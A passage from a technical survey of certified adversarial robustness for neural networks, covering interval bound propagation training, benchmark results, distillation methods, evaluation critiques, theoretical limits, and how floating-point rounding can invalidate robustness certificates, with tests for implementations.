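where cross-entropy is the usual loss log(1 + Σexp(−dₖ)) from the section on linear classifiers. The second part is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

Training starts with κ at 1 and epsilon at 0, so the network at first trains in the ordinary way. Then κ falls slowly to 1/2 while epsilon rises to its target. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual rise in epsilon necessary. They don't prove why, but in a linear classifier too large an epsilon drives all the weights to zero, and the very wide boxes of an untrained network probably have the same effect.

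The target epsilon in training can exceed the epsilon used for testing. For example, the MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues tested at 0.1 was trained at 0.2. According to Melis and colleagues, Shi and colleagues later stabilised the early phase of training by choosing starting weights that make the boxes grow at a constant rate from layer to layer. This controls the size of the boxes but not their tightness.

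### The results of 2018

Gowal and colleagues checked their trained networks with IBP alone and again with an integer-programming solver that switched to a linear program after ten minutes. The table gives the verified error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies or that the method cannot prove robust. The solver's column may slightly overstate the exact figure because images the solver could not settle count as errors.

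| Test images | Epsilon | IBP alone | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

On MNIST at 0.3, the solver certified only 16 more images out of 10,000 than IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it certified 590 more, so the bounds there were still noticeably loose. That was also the only setting in which the older method based on dual linear programs gave a better network. In the other settings, IBP improved on earlier results by a large margin. The best verified error published before was 19.32% for MNIST at 0.3 and 78.22% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

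They also trained their largest network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. Epsilon was 1/255. Because the exact solver was too slow, they computed the verified error with IBP alone.

| Training | Ordinary test error | Error under attack | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84% | 100% | none obtained |
| Adversarial | 51.52% | 70.03% | none obtained |
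| IBP | 84.04% | 90.88% | 93.87% |

The guarantee covers about 6% of the images, while random guessing would get only 0.1% right. But the network classified only 16% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 51% after ordinary training. The adversarially trained network made fewer errors even under attack, so it would have been the better choice for anyone who didn't need a proof.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

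Mao and colleagues report that IBP training consistently outperforms training on tighter relaxations. This is unexpected because CROWN's bounds, for example, are usually much tighter than IBP's, so a loss based on them should be closer to the true worst-case loss and should produce better networks.

The usual explanation for IBP's advantage, credited to Jovanović and colleagues, is that tight bounds make the optimisation harder. De Palma attributes the advantage to IBP's bounds being relatively smooth and continuous. A single ReLU shows how CROWN's bounds can be discontinuous. Let z vary from −1 to U. CROWN's lower line for max(0, z) is 0 when U is at most 1 and z when U is greater than 1. Its lower bound therefore drops from 0 to −1 when U passes 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. IBP's lower bound stays at 0. In general, IBP builds its bounds from sums, products, absolute values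 and maxima, all of which change continuously with the weights.

If this explanation is right, tighter bounds should catch up once someone makes the optimisation easier. De Palma mentions recent attempts to do so, along with evidence that networks trained on tighter relaxations can represent more functions.

Mao and colleagues study how IBP training changes the network. For linear networks they prove, under rather restrictive conditions, that a small step reducing the extra loss caused by the box doesn't reduce the tightness. They call the effect a strong regularisation, meaning that it restricts which functions the network can easily represent. As in the example with t, the network loses paths whose contributions cancel.

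Their measurements fit this account. Tightness starts low (about 0.056 in the earlier example with random weights), and after training it depends mostly on the method. The next table is for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is 100% minus the verified error, which here comes from a branch-and-bound verifier. COLT trains on attacks inside a relaxation without IBP, IBP-R adds a weak IBP term to adversarial training, and SABR applies IBP to a small part of the box.

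| Method | Tightness at 2/255 | Ordinary / certified accuracy | Tightness at 8/255 | Ordinary / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.001 | 81.2% / – | 0.007 | 69.3% / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

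Ordinary accuracy falls as tightness rises, at both values of epsilon. Certified accuracy is highest for the tightest networks at 8/255, but at 2/255 the best network has a tightness of only 0.033. A good verifier can apparently certify networks with fairly loose boxes when epsilon is small, and raising the tightness further then lowers accuracy without much benefit. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications, so small differences between rows mean little.

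The regularisation also affects the best shape for a network. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP, accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers. Extra width kept helping, though less and less. In their figures for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, doubling the width lowered certified accuracy from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that wider networks had higher certified accuracy in every setting.

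Layer width matters partly because a narrow layer can enlarge boxes even when it loses no information about the data points. Suppose the data lie in a randomly oriented 50-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. A linear layer with 50 units can then compress every point, and the next layer can restore it perfectly. But after both layers, IBP's box is about 32 times as wide as the input box, and even the exact box is 5.6 times as wide.

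### Mixing boxes with adversarial examples

Since high tightness isn't always needed, the best recent methods use IBP in smaller doses and combine it with adversarial training. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, IBP gives an upper bound, and the training loss lies somewhere in between:

- MTL-IBP adds the two losses with weights 1 − α and α.
- CC-IBP mixes the score differences in the same proportions before calculating the loss.
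- SABR finds an adversarial example and propagates a small box around it that lies inside the full box.

None of these losses is a sound bound on the worst case, but the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network was trained. It comes from a sound verifier that checks the finished network.

The best α can be very small. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.05 down to 0.0005 with their own method. Ordinary accuracy rose as α decreased. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply when too little of the IBP loss remained.

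### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks classify better than certifiable ones, so two methods from 2026 use them as teachers in a form of distillation, where one network (the student) trains to imitate another. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss when the student's activations just before the last layer differ from the teacher's, both on adversarial examples and on IBP bounds.

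Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT compares the class probabilities instead. The student is trained to match, on an adversarial example, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the original image. A separate IBP loss makes the student verifiable. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger score difference between the correct class and a rival, and they suggest that the teacher helps by setting a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90% and a rival 5%, the student's ideal score difference is log(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9.

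The students become certifiable even though their teachers are not. De Palma's teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 88.23%, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The student had an ordinary accuracy of 81.55%, and the verifier could certify 64.4% of those images. At 8/255, the student's ordinary accuracy was 23 percentage points below the teacher's.

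Melis and colleagues collected the following results, given as ordinary / certified accuracy:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
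| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, is designed so that no score can change by more than the largest change to an input, and this works unusually well at 8/255. Among ReLU networks, the best certified accuracy at 8/255 has risen only from about 32% in 2018 to just under 36% eight years later. The gains at small epsilon are much larger. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels and 1/255, CC-Dist reaches 28.62% ordinary accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy, compared with about 16% and 6% for the network of Gowal and colleagues, although De Palma also used a stronger verifier.

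Better verifiers alone would not close the remaining gap. For the AD-CERT network at 2/255, a perfect verifier could raise the certified accuracy from 65.08% to at most 68.39%, the share of images on which strong attacks fail.

### Doubts about the rankings

The small differences in such tables deserve suspicion. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) object to comparing methods by a single configuration each. Every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so the winner may depend on the trade-off each team chose. Kaulen and colleagues used the same automated search to configure IBP, CROWN-IBP (which trains on the faster version of CROWN), SABR and MTL-IBP, and compared all the configurations where neither accuracy could rise without the other falling.

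The older methods performed better than their reputation suggested. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's ordinary accuracy was almost 6 percentage points higher than the best published result. At 8/255, all four methods achieved some of the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and they differed only modestly. Part of the improvement came from moving gradually from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss, a step that Gowal and colleagues had used but later work had dropped as unnecessary. The newer methods still performed better for small epsilon, with SABR generally better for ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy.

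A more basic problem is that researchers commonly choose their settings based on performance on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep the results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, choosing settings on a held-out fifth of the training images instead, and every method performed worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance on new images, though part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

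They didn't test the distillation methods, CC-Dist and AD-CERT, and the ranking of those two is unsettled. De Palma reports an average certified accuracy of 64.43% for CC-Dist at 2/255 over six training runs. Melis and colleagues got 59.80% when they trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and the settings they used for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. The two CC-Dist results differ by nearly five points, which makes AD-CERT's lead of half a point hard to interpret.

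### What IBP can and cannot prove in principle

Training might fail because no network with good IBP bounds exists. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a result of this kind for three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. No ReLU network lets IBP prove the correct class around all three points for *every* radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbours.

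To see why, suppose that such a network exists. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, some interval strictly between them has an IBP range that contains that output. Applied to −1 and 1, this gives an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose IBP range contains 0. For a radius slightly below 1, the interval around 0 contains [a, b], so its IBP range must also contain 0 and the check fails.

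The word "every" is essential, because any single radius below 1 is easy. For a radius of 0.9, take

f(x) = 0.1 − ReLU(x − 0.9) − ReLU(−x − 0.9).

Around 0, both ReLUs are zero and IBP gives exactly 0.1. Around 2, the first ReLU is at least 0.2, so the output is at most −0.1, and the same holds around −2 by symmetry. This network is robust for every radius below 1, but IBP proves it only for radii below 0.95. Replacing 0.9 with a number v closer to 1, and 0.1 with 1 − v, raises IBP's limit to (1 + v)/2, so the gap can be made as small as we like but not zero.

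Their second theorem fixes the radius but allows only one hidden layer. The points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating classes, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For a radius α of at most 1, IBP cannot prove such a network robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more when α = 0.5. Robust networks with one hidden layer do exist for these points, since Mirman and colleagues also construct one for any finite set of labelled points on a line.

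Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that ReLU networks with good IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Wang and colleagues later showed that two hidden layers are enough, and that converting an arbitrary network into such a form is NP-hard. These theorems are consistent with the three-point result because an approximation always leaves some error, and the margin around 0 shrinks to zero as the radius approaches 1.

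The three-point theorem seems too weak to explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, although Mirman and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation. Benchmarks use one fixed epsilon, generally far below half the distance between images of different classes. At such an epsilon, the approximation theorems imply that suitable networks exist, but these networks may be enormous and may do badly on new images. Mao and colleagues also cite a proof that IBP training of a sufficiently wide network reaches the lowest possible training loss with high probability, but this proof doesn't cover accuracy on new images either.

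## Rounding errors and tests of an implementation

The bounds so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers approximately and round the result of almost every operation. A program can therefore follow the absolute-value rule and still return an upper limit slightly below the true maximum, which makes the certificate false. Programming mistakes can make the limit too low by a much larger amount.

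### Where rounding enters

Most programs use floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. The effects of rounding are easier to see on an imaginary machine that keeps three decimal digits.

Rounding can make the box exclude valid inputs before the program uses any weights. Suppose an input varies from 0.334 to 1. The machine rounds the sum of the limits, 1.334, to 1.33 and halves it to get a centre of 0.665. The radius is 0.333, so the centre plus the radius is 0.998, and the box no longer contains the inputs between 0.998 and 1. A program can prevent this by calculating the radius from the rounded centre, as the larger of u − c and c − l, rounded up if necessary. Here that gives a radius of 0.335 and the box [0.33, 1], which is slightly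 too wide but contains every input.

The machine then rounds each product and each partial sum, so the order of the additions can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. Just above 2⁵³, double precision can represent only even numbers, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³ and the result is 0. Calculating 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead gives 1. In single precision, the same thing happens at 2²⁴. Programmers often don't control the order, which can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program processes at once.

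### The error of a dot product

The standard error bound uses the unit roundoff u, the largest relative error that a single rounding can cause. If a format has p significant binary digits and results are rounded to the nearest number in it, u is 2⁻ᵖ. In single precision this is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

To compute w·x with n inputs, a program rounds each product wᵢxᵢ once and then passes it through at most n − 1 additions. Each rounding multiplies the term by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, so n roundings change it by at most the fraction (1 + u)ⁿ − 1. If nu is less than 1, this fraction is at most

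γₙ = nu / (1 − nu).

Adding up the errors of all the terms gives

|computed value − w·x| ≤ γₙ·|w|·|x|.

The right-hand side is again a sum of absolute values, equal to the spread of the function over a box in which each input varies by the fraction γₙ of its own value. In the worst case, rounding therefore acts like a small perturbation of the inputs. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that the bound holds for every order of summation. The bound holds only if no intermediate result is too large for the format, and a complete analysis adds a tiny term for products too close to zero.

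The table gives γₙ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image:

| Format | u | γₙ for n = 784 |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | 2⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |
| Single precision | 2⁻²⁴ | 0.000047 |
| Double precision | 2⁻⁵³ | 0.00000000000009 |

If all pixels lie between 0 and 1, the single-precision error is at most 0.000047 times the sum of the absolute weights. Raising epsilon by 0.000047, about 1/84 of one step of an 8-bit pixel, would change the bound by as much as this maximum error. In half precision, the error formula is almost useless for 784 inputs. It stops working at 2,048 inputs, where the product of n, the number of inputs, and the unit roundoff u reaches 1.

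The error bound depends on |w|·|x| rather than w·x, so the error can exceed the result when large terms cancel. In the example with 2⁵³, the exact answer is 1, but the absolute values of the terms add up to more than 2⁵⁴, so the error bound is about 6.

Actual rounding errors are often far smaller than the worst-case bounds. *TAO* (2025), which describes a system for checking neural network computations done by someone else, reports that measured errors in two language models were 100 to 1,000 times below the bounds. For an image network, the measured errors and the bounds were both around 0.00001. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) treats the rounding errors as independent random variables with mean zero and derives bounds that hold with a chosen probability. Such bounds describe typical data well, but they aren't a certificate, because an adversary can look for inputs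 on which the errors add up.

### False certificates in practice

Linear classifiers show the problem most clearly because their safe radius is exact, so even a tiny overestimate is an error. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, looked for misclassified inputs within the computed radius of such classifiers. They used Euclidean radii rather than boxes, but the safe radius for a box is also a quotient of rounded sums. In their weaker setting, the length of the change to the input had to be within the radius when calculated with ordinary rounding, while the stronger setting required the true length to be within it.

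| Classifiers | Violations, weaker setting | Violations, stronger setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | over 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, worst case | 23.24% | 0.16% |

With exact arithmetic, every entry would be zero. The difference between the columns suggests that most of the violations in the weaker setting depend on measuring the change inaccurately. The overestimates were sometimes tiny, for example in the 13th decimal place of the radius, but with inputs and a constant in the billions, Jin and colleagues found errors of up to about 1,000 in the radius.

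In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested box certificates for neural networks. They used a complete verifier based on integer programming, 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and five methods of computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found an image within the certified box that the running network classified differently. The fastest method, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

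The 82 cases can't be used to estimate how often ordinary certificates fail, because Jia and Rinard first darkened each image until the verifier could only just certify it. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images, but because its bounds are looser, it certified none of the darkened ones and so made no wrong certifications there. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN certify a network wrongly when they chose the weights themselves.

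Murray tested a certifier that does all its own calculations in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. For three normally trained image networks, Murray found no false certificates for unaltered test images at the usual radii. Murray also tested an MNIST classifier with weights chosen so that very large numbers cancel in its last layer. It still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similar CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false.

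Rounding is therefore a minor concern when someone certifies their own well-behaved network with some slack. It matters much more when the network comes from a stranger, because an analysis in exact arithmetic can't distinguish the two cases.

### The ideal network and the program that runs

Rounding errors affect the network as well as the verifier. The network runs in floating point, so its output can differ from that of the ideal network in the proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, where the bounds contain the exact output, from practical soundness, where they contain every output the deployed program can produce.

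A verifier can return an interval that is correct for the ideal sum but doesn't contain the program's result. The sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ is an example. In double precision, adding from left to right gives exactly 2, with no rounding at any step, so a careful verifier that uses this order returns the interval [2, 2]. But a program that starts with 2⁵³, adds the ones one at a time and then subtracts 2⁵³ loses both ones to rounding and returns 0.

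If the program always adds in the same known order, interval bounds that follow this order and the program's precision will cover its output. Otherwise, this isn't guaranteed. *No Soundness in the Real World* also proves that simple rules, such as adding the numbers in decreasing order, don't always find the lowest possible result. Its authors suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

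One test of existing verifiers used networks built to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of summation. On a graphics processor, one network had an accuracy of 98.11% when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one at a time. None of the ten verifier configurations was practically sound. All ten missed the network sensitive to precision and the hardest of the three sensitive to order, though all ten caught the easiest. Because these networks are artificial, the experiment is evidence about tampering rather than accidents.

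### Outward rounding

The classic remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that each computed interval contains the exact one, whatever the size of the numbers. When Jin and colleagues calculated the safe radii of their random linear classifiers this way, the violations fell to zero in both settings.

PyRAT, one of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, has a sound mode of this kind, which applies the most pessimistic rounding to each operation (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). The mode runs on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, and users can switch it off for speed. Its guarantee applies to the ideal network.

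GPUPoly, a verifier based on linear relaxations, aims to give bounds that also hold for the running program. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2021) describes how it rounds outwards and widens the terms of every sum by one representable number to allow for other orders of summation. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. It also rules out the standard matrix libraries, which don't let a program round the two limits in opposite directions. GPUPoly can still verify a network with 34 layers and about a million units in roughly 34.5 milliseconds.

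It is less clear whether the widening covers every order of operations, which is what Müller and colleagues intend. They take the technique from a 2004 paper by Miné. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that zonotope bounds widened with a technique from the same paper can still miss some results. Müller and colleagues' verifier, GPUPoly, was not among the ten configurations tested in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

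The widening can also prevent a verifier from issuing certificates. Murray ran GPUPoly in single precision on five image networks, and it could certify almost nothing on four of them. Even after Murray reduced GPUPoly's allowance for rounding below what soundness requires, GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three of the five.

### An added error term

The alternative is to calculate the bound in the usual way and then subtract a proven limit on the rounding error. For a linear classifier this takes one extra line. Let m be the smallest score difference between the correct class y and a rival k according to the absolute-value rule, calculated in double precision so that its own error is negligible. The running program computes the two scores separately in single precision. Over the box, each |xᵢ| is at most |cᵢ| + rᵢ, so the two rounding errors together are at most

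E = γₙ₊₁·((|w_y| + |wₖ|)·(|c| + r) + |b_y| + |bₖ|).

The index is n + 1 because adding the constant causes one more rounding. If m is greater than E, no input that the program can receive within the box changes the answer.

The spread depends on the difference between the two rows, but E depends on the sum of their absolute weights. Murray explains that the program rounds the two scores independently, so their errors needn't cancel. For the earlier rows (13, 11) and (12, 9), the difference is (1, 2) and the sum is (25, 20). Adding the same large number to every weight in both rows leaves the exact classifier unchanged but increases the program's rounding errors.

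For a deep network, Murray applies such bounds layer by layer. Rounding error from one layer grows or shrinks in the next, and each layer adds error of its own. The final check subtracts one error term for the original input and another for the other inputs in the region. The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor and loses few certificates, except on CIFAR-10. Comparing the single-precision network with a double-precision run before deployment recovers most of that loss. In half precision, the error terms become too large for any useful certificate.

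Jia and Rinard suggest removing the uncertainty from rounding by restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, so that the verifier's arithmetic can match the network's exactly. This requires a different kind of network, and they note that researchers know less about training such networks to be robust.

One can also verify the program's code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tries this with general software verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC solved 162 tasks correctly and ran out of time or memory on all the others. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

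### Why a fixed margin is not a proof

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying the network for ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because a fixed margin has no connection to the size of the rounding errors. Subtracting a small constant instead of doing the error analysis has the same problem.

For a linear classifier with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 and absolute weights that add up to 40 in each of its two rows, the error term E can reach about 0.0037. Reducing epsilon by 0.00001 adds at most 0.00001 × 80 = 0.0008 to the guaranteed score difference, which is too little to cover the worst case. A fixed threshold of 0.01 on the score difference would be enough here. But multiplying all the weights by 1,000 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged and raises E to 3.7, far more than the threshold.

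Jin and colleagues likewise constructed linear classifiers for which violations still occurred after the certified radius was reduced by 0.1. Subtracting a margin guarantees robustness only if the program derives the margin from the number of inputs, their magnitude, the weights and the precision. A margin derived this way is the error term from the previous section.

### Tests and what they reveal

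A rounding analysis assumes that the program implements the right formula. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the experiments use separate Python code that has no such proof, so that code needs testing. The following tests take little compute, and each detects faults that some of the others miss.

| Test | Expected result | Faults it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Set every half-width to zero | Both limits equal the ordinary output | A missing or misplaced constant, or different preprocessing |
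| Evaluate one affine layer at each output's worst corner | The value equals the limit | A spread that is too large or too small |
| Evaluate all corners for up to about ten inputs | The extreme values equal the limits | A wrongly chosen worst corner |
| Evaluate the whole network at random inputs from the box | No output lies outside the limits | Limits that are much too narrow, including faults in the activations |
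| Increase epsilon in steps | The limits never move inwards | Wrong handling of activations that both fall and rise |
| Repeat the calculation with the sign-splitting form | Both forms give the same limits | A mistake in only one of them |

The first tests should use small whole numbers for the weights and limits, with intervals of even width so that the centres are whole too. Floating-point arithmetic is exact for these numbers, so the tests can check for exact equality. Tests with realistic weights need a tolerance, and γₙ·|w|·|x| is a better choice than an arbitrary small number. The weights should have mixed signs and the half-widths should differ, because mistakes can go unnoticed with simpler data.

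The second and third tests overlap, but some programs calculate the bound by evaluating the function at the corner they select as the worst, so they pass the second test even if they select the wrong one. Both tests check for equality, so they apply only to a single affine layer. For a whole network, an excessive spread can go unnoticed because IBP bounds are loose.

Random inputs are a weak test of a bound in high dimensions. In the first section's example of 784 equal weights, the worst case was about 48 standard deviations from the mean. If a faulty program reported a bound only half that far from the mean, it would still be about 24 standard deviations away, and no realistic number of random samples would reveal the fault. The same test on a function of three variables would reveal it quickly.

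The epsilon test finds faults such as bounding the absolute-value function by evaluating it only at the ends of the interval. A program with this fault correctly returns [0, 1] for the interval [0, 1], but for the wider interval [−0.5, 1.5] it returns [0.5, 1.5], raising the lower limit from 0 to 0.5. The test suits IBP but not CROWN, whose bounds can become tighter as epsilon grows because CROWN may switch to a different lower line.

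### Common mistakes on small numbers

The table shows how several common mistakes affect the earlier worked example, with weights (2, −3, 0.5), constant 2 and half-widths (1, 1, 2). The function's value at the centre is 7 and its spread is 6.

| Mistake | Reported range | Correct range | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the full width as the half-width | [−5, 19] | [1, 13] | Too wide |
| Taking the absolute value after multiplying | [7, 7] | [1, 13] | Unsound |
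| Adding the constant to the radius as well | [−1, 15] | [1, 13] | Too wide |
| The same mistake with the constant −2 | [−1, 7] | [−3, 9] | Unsound |
| Forgetting to divide the half-widths by a scale of 0.5 | [1, 13] | [−5, 19] | Unsound |

Using the full width instead of the half-width gives valid bounds, but they are looser than necessary. If the program repeats the mistake at every layer, the factor of 2 compounds, and after ten linear layers the box is 1,024 times wider than the one IBP should give. A developer may well attribute the extra width to the known looseness of IBP. The corner tests on a single layer detect the mistake, but the zero-radius, random-input and epsilon tests pass despite it.

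The second mistake is to calculate |Wr| instead of |W|r. The contributions 2, −3 and 1 then add up to zero, and the program reports that the output cannot change. The two formulas agree when all the weights in a row are positive, so test data should include weights of mixed signs. The zero-radius test can't detect this mistake either, but checking the output at almost any point in the box can.

The third mistake often comes from processing the radius with the code for an ordinary layer, which adds the constant automatically. The result is too wide if the constant is positive and too narrow if it is negative. The mistake shows up immediately in the zero-radius test, where the reported spread is 2 or −2 instead of 0.

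The last row assumes that the function takes standardised features and that the centre is already in standardised units, but the half-widths are still in the original units. Every test above can pass if it also draws its points in standardised units, because the program then computes correct bounds for the wrong box. A test can find this mistake only if it chooses the corners in the original units and runs them through the complete program, including the standardisation.
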